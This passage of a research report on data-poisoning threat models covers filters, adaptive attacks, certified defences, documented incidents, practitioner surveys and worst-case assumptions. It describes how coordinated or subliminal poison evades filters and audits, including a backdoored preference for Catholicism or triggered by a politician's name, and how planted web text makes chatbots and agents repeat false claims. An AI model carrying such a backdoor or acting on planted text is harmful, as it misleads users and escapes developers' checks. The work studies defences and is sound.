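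TRIM can do harm because it always discards some points. If the poison fits the model well, TRIM discards unusual but clean points instead, and the poison makes up a larger share of what remains. In an artificial example, TRIM missed some poisoned points once they made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given their exact number.

Attacks that took more care to avoid detection did less damage to models without a defence. The attacks also used a lot of poison, often more than 20% of the data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues justify this by pointing out that many industrial sensors are the same model and share the same weaknesses, so an attacker who can break into one can break into many. Few attackers who plant data on the web could poison that large a share.

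The attacker also knew something about the defence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed their measure of risk knowing that leading defences reject points that have large errors or strongly influence the model. Anyone who reads the published research could do the same. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker doesn't need to know which defence a developer has chosen if the likely ones all assume that poison looks unusual. The researchers also proposed a defence that uses the uncertainty in the model's predictions to set a range and rejects points outside it. It beat most of the others when there was a lot of stealthy poison, but they tested it on an attack that wasn't designed to evade it.

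### Which knowledge mattered most

Attackers who tuned their poison to the learner benefited most from the knowledge they needed to build a surrogate that closely matched it. For malware detectors, this was knowledge of the features. Image classifiers have few features to hide, so the model type and training method mattered more, and an attacker can often guess both from common practice.

In these experiments, attackers seldom needed the exact training data to succeed, as long as they could collect plenty of similar data. This fits the theory, in which keeping the training data secret helps most when the dataset has few examples and many noisy features.

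Attacks that teach the behaviour directly, such as the dictionary attack or a textbook advert in worked reasoning, lost little or still succeeded when the attacker knew almost nothing about the learner. Assuming full knowledge therefore probably exaggerates the danger of these attacks only slightly, and the assumption to examine is the attacker's access to the data. For finely tuned poison, full knowledge can raise the success rate from 3% to 50%, so a high success rate with full knowledge is weak evidence of a practical threat until someone repeats the test with a realistic surrogate.

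## Judging a defence against an attacker who knows it

A defence that stops every published attack may fail against a new one, because attackers can study the defence before they choose the poisoned data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, pointed out that the number of possible attacks is almost limitless, so success against the known ones proves little. Researchers can get stronger evidence by attacking the defence with full knowledge of how it works, or by proving a limit on the harm any attack could do.

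### Setting up an adaptive test

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which deals with attacks on finished models, also requires that the attacker start only after the defender has settled every detail of the defence. The attacker may then do anything the threat model allows. If the defender later changes the defence, the new version needs to be tested with a new attack designed for it.

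The paper also recommends trying several attacks on each input and counting the best result. Suppose two attacks each succeed on half of the inputs, but on different halves. Reported separately, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who picks the right one for each input always succeeds.

Even an adaptive test can be too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 defences for finished models, although the designers of nearly all of them had run adaptive tests. Designers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues worked roughly as follows:

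1. Read the paper and the code, and list reasons why the defence might fail.
2. Find the parts that the protection really depends on, and aim at those.
3. Choose a measure of progress that rises only as the attack gets closer to succeeding.
4. Start with a simple attack, and use what it reveals to design the next one.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" found that no single attack would have beaten all 13 defences it tested, and concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. Adaptive testing of poisoning defences follows the same steps but takes more computation, because each attempt usually means training another model.

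Many defences against poisoning have never been tested against an attacker who knows how they work. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. The newest of the five attacks the papers used most often dated from 2021. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images. When Abad and colleagues ran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs, only one both blocked the backdoors and kept the model accurate.

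Some designers test their defences against an attacker who knows them. The filter in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which protects models that summarise text, screens training items by how strongly each one influences the model. When the attacker spread the poison evenly across levels of influence, the filter caught 73.8% of it, down from 90.4%. A separate check on the trained models still flagged all the poisoned ones, but narrowly, with a score of 8.1 against a threshold of 7.5.

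*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) proposes a defence that relies on models learning poisoned images faster than clean ones. The defence's designers tested it against an attack they built to make models learn the poisoned images more slowly. The attack succeeded 99.99% of the time without the defence and never with it. This is encouraging, but the designers of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also reported good results.

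The choice of targets also affects how successful an attack appears. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise averaging an attack's success over random targets, because some inputs are much easier to poison than others. They can predict which inputs are easier from a clean model alone. They recommend judging attacks on the hardest targets and want defenders to identify and protect the easiest ones first.

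### A limit that covers every attack

Steinhardt and colleagues studied a defender who removes outliers and then trains a classifier on what is left. The attacker knows the algorithm and the clean data, and adds $\varepsilon n$ poisoned points to $n$ clean ones. They derived a limit on the damage in three steps:

1. With enough data, a model's average loss on new examples is close to its average loss on the clean training data.
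2. Losses are never negative, so the total loss on the clean data is at most the total loss on the clean and poisoned data together.
3. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so that total is no higher than it would be for any other model $\theta$. Against a given $\theta$, the attacker can do no better than to put every poisoned point where the loss of $\theta$ is highest.

For any model $\theta$, this gives

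$$\text{worst-case loss} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_0} \ell(\theta; x, y) \;+\; \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

where $D_0$ is the clean data, $\ell$ is the loss and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of points that the filter lets through. The defender then searches for the $\theta$ that makes the right-hand side smallest. The formula depends on the filter and the amount of poison but not on any particular attack, so it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of.

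The search for $\theta$ also produces an attack. Each step finds the point, among those the filter allows, that is worst for the current model, and these points together form a poisoned dataset. If the loss is convex and the poison cannot affect the filter, the training loss this attack causes approaches the limit as the number of poisoned points grows. The defender therefore learns how high an attack could push the training loss and that the limit does not greatly overstate it.

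The limit is approximate, because it relies on step 1 and on the filter not removing important clean data. It also doesn't apply to neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an ideal filter that knows the true centre of each class and discards points too far from their class centre. They then tested a more realistic filter that estimates the centres from all the data, including the poison. The table gives the highest error rates they found, with the amount of poison measured relative to the clean data.

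| Dataset | Poison | Error without poison | Filter knows the true centres | Filter estimates the centres from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s (13,007 images) | 30% | 1% | At most 4% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish (1,800 images) | 30% | 1% | At most 4% | 22% |
| Film reviews from IMDB (25,000) | 3% | 12% | 23% | Not tested |

The ideal filter also came with a guarantee that no attack would raise the error above 7% on the digits or 10% on the dogs and fish. The film reviews were much more vulnerable, even with a tenth as much poison. The digits form two well-separated groups, so a point near enough to its class's centre to pass the filter can do little harm. The reviews have 89,527 features, one for each word, and many of these have nothing to do with whether a review is favourable, so an attacker has many ways to make harmful points that pass the filter.

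The realistic filter failed for the same reason as the filtered average that calculated its limits from poisoned values. The poison moved the estimated centre of a class, so the filter accepted points it would otherwise have rejected. Steinhardt and colleagues could still guarantee that both image datasets were safe with up to 5% poison. A developer who expects more poison could set the filter's limits using a small trusted dataset, or use a fixed rule such as a list of permitted words.

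Calculating the limit requires the clean data, which a developer whose data may already be poisoned does not have. The limit is therefore a tool for comparing defences on known datasets before choosing one.

### Stronger attacks on filters

In 2018 the same three researchers attacked five practical filters, which all calculated their limits from the poisoned data. One filter removed points far from the centre of their class, another removed points far from their nearest neighbours, and a third removed points that a first round of training had fitted badly. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class, and the attacker could add 3% poison.

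Older attacks had failed against these filters, but the new ones raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and the error on the IMDB reviews from 12% to 29%. Koh and colleagues scored each attack against the filter that stopped it best, so the attacker did not need to know which one the defender had chosen. The one new attack they tried on the handwritten 1s and 7s had little effect, as expected from the earlier guarantee.

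Coordinated poison got past the filters because each item looked normal next to the others, as in Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' later experiments. A stronger penalty on complexity made the spam filter more vulnerable, probably because the model could no longer fit both the poison and the clean data. In Demontis and colleagues' full-knowledge tests, by contrast, such a penalty generally reduced the damage.

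Koh and colleagues also tested attacks in which the attacker was wrong about the learner. The attacks still worked when the defender used a different loss function or stopped training early, but the filter that removes badly fitted points greatly reduced the damage in these cases. To get past that filter, the attacker has to predict the defender's final model quite accurately.

These attackers had advantages that a real attacker might lack. They knew the clean training data and the test data, and no person looked at the poisoned examples. The poisoned e-mails were lists of word counts that might not have corresponded to real sentences, so a human reader could have noticed them.

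### Certifying a prediction by vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, guarantee individual predictions without trying to recognise poison at all. Their method has three steps:

1. Split the training data into $k$ separate parts, using a fixed rule that looks only at the contents of each item.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Have the models vote on each new input, and return the class with the most votes.

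Adding or removing an item changes only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. Suppose 100 models vote 60 to 40 that an e-mail is spam. In the worst case, each poisoned item moves one vote from "spam" to "not spam". After nine items the vote is 51 to 49, and the answer is still "spam". A tenth makes it 50 to 50. Levine and Feizi number the classes and settle ties in favour of the lower number, so the tenth item changes the answer only if "not spam" has the lower number.

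In general, the number of items a prediction is sure to survive is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_A$ is the number of votes for the winner, $n_B$ is the number for its strongest rival, and $t$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The half brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing item counts as removing one and adding another, because the altered version may land in a different part. A prediction that survives nine additions is therefore guaranteed to survive only four alterations.

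The guarantee holds no matter what the attacker knows, even if that includes the splitting rule, the training code and every clean item. It requires training to give the same result every time on the same data, so Levine and Feizi sort the items and fix the random seeds.

The developer can also calculate the guarantee from data that may already contain poison. If the models trained on this data vote 60 to 40, removing any nine items would not change the answer, so nine poisoned items cannot have caused it. This shows only that the poison did not change the prediction, which may still be wrong.

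The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of poisoned items at which half of the test images are still classified correctly with a guarantee.

| Dataset | What the attacker can do | Models | Accuracy without poison | Poisoned items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 digits) | Add or remove images | 1,200 | 96% | 448 |
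| MNIST | Add or remove images | 3,000 | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs) | Add or remove images | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove images | 250 | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove images | 1,000 | 45% | None |
| CIFAR-10 | Change labels only | 250 | 90% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | Change labels only | 1,000 | 89% | 392 |

On the digits, the guarantee lowers accuracy only modestly. On the photographs, protecting against nine poisoned images, or 0.018% of the dataset, reduces accuracy to 70%, compared with about 92% for the undefended models in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments. Adding models doesn't always help, because the vote is less decisive when each model is less accurate.

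Protection sacrifices much less accuracy if the attacker can change only the labels. The images can then be trusted, so every model can learn from all of them without their labels, and only the labels need to be split among the models. A developer could justify this narrower threat model if they collect their own images and pay contractors to label them, but not if they download images from the web.

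*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. However, $k$ models cannot guarantee a prediction against more than $k/2$ items. To withstand the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a developer would need to train at least 500 language models, each on about a 500th of the text, and run all of them for every answer. The method also requires the models to vote on a fixed list of classes, which doesn't suit a chatbot that writes free text.

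The same limit explains a poor result in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors. It tested several defences, including a vote among only five models, which can guarantee a prediction against at most two poisoned items. Most combinations of detector and defence left the attack's success rate close to what it was without any defence.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the method's guarantees by giving each item to several models in a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, no defence can improve on the amount of poison voting tolerates by more than a constant factor, provided the voting models need as little data as possible to learn.

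### Exact certificates for very small models

Levine and Feizi's guarantee may be too cautious, since a prediction certified against nine items might hold against 50. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, from February 2026, calculates the true worst case for an ordinary model against an attacker who sees every training step.

The method writes the attacker's permitted changes, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. Each attack the solver finds gives a lower limit on the worst-case damage, and simplified versions of the problem give an upper limit. When the two limits are equal, the solver has proved that no permitted attack does more damage than the worst one it found.

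So far this works only on a very small scale. Every model in the experiments had a single linear layer. One training set contained 80 flowers, another 100 artificial points, and the third 320 diabetes patients. For the artificial points, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst if the attacker flipped up to five labels. With six or more flips, it still gave a valid upper limit on the damage, but the true worst case might have been milder. Faster methods, which produce only such limits, gave no useful guarantee on any of these problems.

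Each certificate also applies to only one random seed and one order of the data, so a developer who retrained with a different seed would need a new one. Researchers can still use the exact results as a benchmark for other attacks and certificates. Costa and colleagues could not get such a proof even for small logistic regression problems, so exact certificates for language models are a very long way off.

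### Poison that filters could not find

Developers of language models therefore have to rely mostly on filters and tests. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning data that made models favour a chosen person, country or religion, although the text looked like ordinary short answers to everyday requests. The poison survived 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data, including a control that removed 10% of the items at random.

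Some of these defences used far more information than a real developer would have. One filter, a language model given a full description of the attack and its target, caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned items across four targets. The other filters in the main comparison caught at most 5.4%, and the filters flagged clean data about as often as poisoned data.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was trained on data meant to promote Catholicism. It then named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of tests when the fully informed filter had cleaned the data, and in 64% when the control had removed items at random. Having another model rewrite every answer reduced the rate to 44%. The strongest defence, a classifier trained on real examples of the poison, completely stopped the attack for only one of the four targets.

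Draganov and colleagues had first tested their filters on older attacks. Both types of filter in the main comparison caught every poisoned item in a standard backdoor dataset, even when given no information about the attack. A developer who had tested them only on that dataset would have thought them excellent.

This attacker needs a lot of control over the data. All the items in the main experiments were poisoned, and the strength of the attack depended on the poisoned share, whereas in Souly and colleagues' experiments it depended on the number of poisoned documents. Someone who can only plant a few comments on web pages would therefore probably fail. The threat is more realistic from someone who publishes a whole fine-tuning dataset or controls the model that generates one. Voting would not help against such an attacker either, because it tolerates only a limited number of poisoned items.

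Filtering is still worthwhile because it stops cruder attacks, but passing a filter is weak evidence that a dataset is safe. If a filter built with knowledge of the attack can't separate poisoned items from clean ones, the developer has to consider who supplied the data and test the finished model. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records, audits of the dataset as a whole and audits of the trained model.

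Audits of the trained model have gaps too. When the researchers asked models directly about their preferences, a language-model judge flagged every test of the simple attack, but also 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. Direct questions were much less effective on a version with a backdoor, in which the preference appeared mainly when the prompt mentioned a particular politician.

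## Comparing the assumed attacker with attackers seen in practice

Attackers in poisoning experiments often know the learner well or control a large share of its data. The attackers in documented cases were mostly users, workers and protesters with ordinary access and little inside knowledge. Few of these cases have a measured effect on a model. In some cases that journalists called poisoning, the attackers probably didn't affect any training data.

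### Attacks on systems that learn from their users

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24 that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Users soon got it to post abusive tweets. Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. The company had built filters and stress-tested the bot before release. In a statement reproduced in the same database, it blamed a coordinated attack by "a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability.

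Whether the attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay was poisoning depends on how it worked, which Microsoft's statement did not explain. PCWorld reported that many people believed users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it learned the phrases as well as repeating them. The attack was poisoning if Tay learned the phrases and later used them with other people, but not if it only repeated them. If it was poisoning, the attackers did it knowing little more than that Tay learned from chat. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* that Tay retrained itself on harmful tweets, which goes further than Microsoft's statement.

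Spam filtering is a clearer case. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a survey of attacks on AI systems, describes how spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Bursztein calls this model skewing, because the attacker tries to shift the boundary between what a classifier accepts and rejects, and lists it as the most common kind of poisoning observed. The spammers needed email accounts and plenty of spam, but not the filter's code or its training data. These attempts show that such attackers exist, but not how much extra spam reached inboxes.

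Malware detectors often learn from labels that shared services assign, and people have sent manipulated samples to such services. It can be hard to tell sabotage from accident. One respondent to a survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, reported that a very common family of malware had skewed a detector in a way that resembled a poisoning attack, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

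Another respondent said that employees of a partner company, who were labelling training data and felt threatened by automation, stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models. They are a real example of the dishonest contractor. They wanted the project to fail, a motive that few threat models mention, and had nothing to gain from any particular wrong prediction.

### Text a model learned and text it looked up

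Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and add the text they find to the prompt. False text on a web page can therefore corrupt the answer without changing the model's parameters. Planting such text is not training-data poisoning, and it is usually easier. The text only has to turn up in a search, whereas poisoned data has to be collected by the crawler, pass the developer's filters, and then have a lasting effect on the model.

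News reports often confuse training-data poisoning with other ways that false posts can affect a model's answers. In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo told users, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group that posts absurd claims to fool AI systems, had been spreading the story. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that DuckDuckGo's language model had "absorbed" the posts, which suggests that the model was trained on them.

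The evidence suggests that the answer came from search rather than training. The answer linked to a story on a fake local news site, according to the Russian-language outlet RTVI's *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа*. It also cited a real ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, which mentioned neither Trump nor his vice president. The answer appeared about 20 days after the supposed death, which would have left very little time to collect the posts, train a model on them and release it. DuckDuckGo does not train the models behind its AI features, as the Polish magazine Krytyka Polityczna's *To głupsze, niż myślisz. Tak manipuluje się twoim chatbotem* notes, yet it was able to correct the answer quickly.

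Attackers need very little text to exploit search. Krytyka Polityczna also describes a study by Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell University, which found that thirteen words could be enough to make an AI agent consistently repeat a planted claim. Passages of 11 to 15 words that closely resembled the user's question were especially persuasive. Such passages could work at the end of an old discussion thread, even after readers had voted them down. The attacker has to guess the question but needs to know almost nothing about the model.

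The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, is harder to classify. A study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models reproduce Russian propaganda, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found popular chatbots citing sites linked to it, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting. A citation is good evidence that a chatbot looked the site up, but not that the network changed what any model had learned. Publishing huge numbers of articles could lead chatbots to look up the sites and also change what models learn in training.

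A researcher could separate the two effects by asking the same questions with web search turned off. If the model still repeated a false claim, it probably learned the claim in training. The claim might still have come from another site, because propaganda outlets copy each other. Tracing it to the Pravda network would require access to the training data, or a comparison with a model trained without the network's articles.

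### Protest campaigns aimed at training data

Some campaigns openly try to poison training data. Artists use Nightshade, a program that slightly alters their images before they post them online. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, the changes are nearly invisible to people but make the images harder for AI systems to learn from. Each artist controls only their own pictures and needs no access to any company's model. Their use of Nightshade is evidence of motive and of access to training data, but it does not show that they have damaged a commercial image generator. TechRadar notes that developers filter and review their data, which makes such systems much harder to poison.

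Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, aims to make AI companies' web crawlers collect faulty code. Its members work for major US AI companies, according to an anonymous source cited by The Register and then by Futurism. If so, they may know more than most outsiders about how developers collect and filter data, but they still have to deliver their poison through the public web. Nobody has established how many websites serve it or whether it has harmed a model. The organisers announced the project, which gave developers a chance to study the poison and filter it out.

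Members of r/poisonai also hope that future models will train on their posts. The group started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Reddit told AdNews that it had used improved detection to catch about 25,000 fake posts and comments, but had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group was clearly satire. A threat model for Reddit data therefore can't assume that moderators will remove text just because it is obviously false.

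The table compares these cases on the points a threat model has to state.

| Case | What the attackers could change | What they needed to know | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Their own conversations with the bot | That it responded to, and perhaps learned from, chat | Abusive tweets, though it may only have repeated them |
| False reports to Gmail | Labels on mail in their accounts | That the filter learned from reports | Attempts to shift the filter |
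| Sabotage by labellers | Labels on the items they received | How to do the labelling task | A survey respondent reported harm to models |
| Nightshade | Their own images | How to run the program | None shown for a commercial model |
| Pravda network | Its own websites and accounts | That chatbots use web pages | Chatbots cited its sites |
| Poison Fountain | Pages on websites that take part | How to attract crawlers | None shown |
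| r/poisonai | Reddit posts | That AI systems use Reddit | A false answer, probably from search |

These attackers added content or labels through positions they already held, and none needed to see the clean training data or edit other people's items. They are therefore much closer to a data-oblivious attacker who can insert a limited number of items than to the nasty-noise attacker. None of the cases shows an outsider planting a hidden backdoor in a deployed model through its training data.

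### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Many optimised attacks calculate gradients to find the most damaging change. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* that attackers outside the laboratory rarely do this. They reason that an attacker will choose the working method that takes the fewest resources, and that guessing from experience often takes fewer than building a surrogate model and optimising against it.

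*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* first reports a search of the AI Incident Database, which found no incident in which anyone had used gradients. The researchers then obtained data from a phishing detector that a well-known cybersecurity company was using. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that attackers had used for decades. They published screenshots of 100 of these pages on the paper's website.

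A third piece of evidence came from a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last, so the number of queries alone is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

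Attackers of real systems may also lack the feedback they need to optimise. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods, and the first layers are meant to block attacks at scale. Because the result depends on more than one layer and is not immediate, an attacker who sees a post disappear would struggle to work out which layer caught it, let alone calculate a gradient.

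This evidence is mostly about fooling models that are already trained, so it supports only a limited conclusion about poisoning. The phishing sample also consisted of pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have excluded any page optimised well enough for the detector to confidently classify it as harmless. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on their evidence to argue that gradient-based attacks are impractical against systems that detect network intrusions.

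Attackers can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges the argument that real attackers don't use gradients, but suggests that an attacker could follow otherwise the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best. Muhamed and colleagues' search for effective poison worked in a similar way. Nightshade's users don't have to calculate anything, because the program works out the changes for them. A threat model should therefore cover the tools an attacker can get as well as the methods they could invent.

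### What practitioners report

Surveys can uncover attacks that never reached the news, but their results depend heavily on what they ask. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations and asked which attack would affect them most. Poisoning came first with 10 choices, while inputs that fool a finished model received only 2. They suggested that the fame of the chatbot Tay might explain this, and one financial technology company mentioned Tay. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The interviews covered fears and preparations, so they do not show how often poisoning happens.

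In a 2022 study, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17%) said yes, but only five descriptions of what had happened fitted an attack on machine learning. Three involved fooling a trained model, and in two of those the respondents doubted that it was deliberate. The other two were poisoning, including the sabotage by labellers. Most of the remaining answers were vague or concerned data breaches and ordinary computer crime.

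Two cases among 139 people is 1.4%. The respondents were volunteers whom the researchers recruited through personal contacts and online communities, and even a random sample of that size would leave a plausible range of about 0.2% to 5% for the true rate. Respondents who thought poisoning was irrelevant to their work most often said that outsiders could not reach their data. Others doubted that anyone would have a motive to poison it.

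A much larger survey from 2025 produced a much higher figure. IO, which sells an information security management platform, polled 3,001 security managers in the UK and US, and 26% said their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the past year. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* commented that people had previously considered such attacks more theoretical than widespread.

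Some of the difference could be real growth, but the 26% figure is based on unconfirmed claims of attacks. In the 2022 study, asking for details reduced 24 reported incidents to two cases of poisoning. Security managers may not work directly with the models, and some may count corrupted files or false search results as poisoning. IO also sells products to companies worried about security. Without descriptions of the incidents, the figure is better evidence of concern about poisoning than of how often attackers change what a model learns.

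The newest academic survey, by Kakkad and colleagues, covered only 12 professionals, too few to settle the matter. Those with a background in cybersecurity were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. If this holds more widely, security staff and model developers will answer surveys differently even when asked about the same systems.

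### How much data outsiders can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared researchers' assumptions with the access companies give, using a larger survey of 271 people who worked on AI systems. About 72% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said it was public. Only 1.8% gave outsiders access to the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs, which is roughly what a full-knowledge attacker needs. A quarter of respondents did not answer all four questions about access.

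Private training data may still come from public sources that an attacker can reach. The table compares the share of training data that attackers altered in published experiments with the share that survey respondents took from public sources. The two figures marked "under" are rough upper limits, because the survey's answer options did not match the ranges used for the papers. About 21% of respondents skipped the question.

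| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that altered this much | Backdoor papers that altered this much | Respondents who took this much from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30.3% |
| Less than 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10% to 30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% |
| More than 30% | 3 | 0 | Under 30.3% |

Most papers studied attackers who alter 10% to 30% of the data, although few respondents took that much of their data from public sources. The mismatch is probably worse than the table shows, because one attacker can rarely control all of a company's public data. If a company took 40% of its data from the web, an outsider would have to write nearly all of those pages to control about 40% of the data.

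But a company that takes only a small share of its training data from public sources can still be backdoored. If 1% of a dataset of 10 million documents comes from the web, that is 100,000 documents, far more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor needed. Almost half of the respondents also fine-tuned models from other organisations, so someone could have poisoned those models before the respondents received them.

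The survey dates from mid-2023, and the researchers did not seek out people who only used services such as ChatGPT. Most respondents worked with much smaller inputs than a modern language model's. Grosse and colleagues also warned that respondents could report only the routes into their systems that they knew about, so the real exposure might be higher.

### How much the lack of known cases proves

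A successful attack enters the public record only if someone notices it, recognises it as an attack and reports it. Suppose there have been $N$ successful attacks of some kind, and each has an independent probability $p$ of becoming public. The chance that nobody has heard of any is

$$(1-p)^N$$

If half of such successful attacks become public, the chance that 20 of them all remain unknown is about one in a million. If only 5% become public, the chance is 36%. The lack of known cases is therefore informative only if a fairly high share of successful attacks becomes public.

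If outsiders were often ruining popular chatbots with crude poisoning attacks, somebody would probably have noticed the damage, even if they could not identify the cause. Tay's users saw its abusive tweets at once, and people complain when a filter blocks their legitimate mail. But neither users nor ordinary tests are likely to find a backdoor that works only with a secret trigger. They are also likely to miss a slight preference for one company's products, which users could easily mistake for an honest recommendation.

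Companies that do find evidence of poisoning have little reason to publicise it and no settled way to do so. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) noted that AI security incident reporting lacked practical standards. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still listed attacks on a model's integrity among the incidents that companies had no clear way to detect, trace to an attacker or repair. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association for technology professionals, 35% of European organisations could not say whether an AI-powered cyberattack had hit them. That question was not about poisoning, but the result suggests that many organisations would also struggle to say whether a poisoning attack had hit them.

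The record can also exaggerate the threat. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE, and found that academics had staged some of them without malice. These cases show that an attack can work on a real system, but not that anyone wants to use it maliciously. Protesters are probably overrepresented because they seek publicity, while a company promoting its products or a government spreading propaganda would rather go unnoticed.

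Past cases are also a poor guide to the future when attacks become easier. An artist no longer needs to understand machine learning to alter an image, and a website owner can join Poison Fountain without creating any poisoned data. Apruzzese's team collected its phishing data in 2022, when attackers had different tools and fewer widely used chatbots to target.

The lack of a confirmed backdoor is therefore no evidence that secret ones are common, and only weak evidence that there are none. A developer could get better evidence by estimating $p$ for their own systems. Staff could plant harmless test poison without telling the people who check the data and the trained model, then measure how much of it those people find.

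## Deciding whether the worst case is the right assumption

Researchers often test defences against an attacker who knows everything, although the attackers in documented cases knew far less. Supporters consider this prudent, while critics say it exaggerates the danger and leads developers to adopt protection they don't need. Much of the argument has been about attacks on finished models, but most of it also applies to poisoning.

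### The case for assuming the worst

Training data and code that a defender means to keep secret can leak. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* describes a facial recognition service that exposed both to anyone through a misconfigured web service. A defence that relied on hiding either would then have been useless. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that defences based on obscurity have repeatedly proved unreliable in machine learning.

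The best argument against assuming the worst case is that some secrets are easier to keep than others. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls full-knowledge attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems, because companies usually guard their models' parameters closely. This argument only partly holds for poisoning, because an attacker rarely needs the final parameters, which don't exist yet when they choose the poison, and much of the training data comes from public sources that nobody can hide.

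Attackers also improve. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* got around seven of the nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. But Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to move first, because the defender can collect examples of the attack and train against them. Someone who poisons web pages has to move first, since text they post today must get past whatever filter a developer is using a year from now. The developer loses this advantage when training ends, because they can't filter data out of a finished model.

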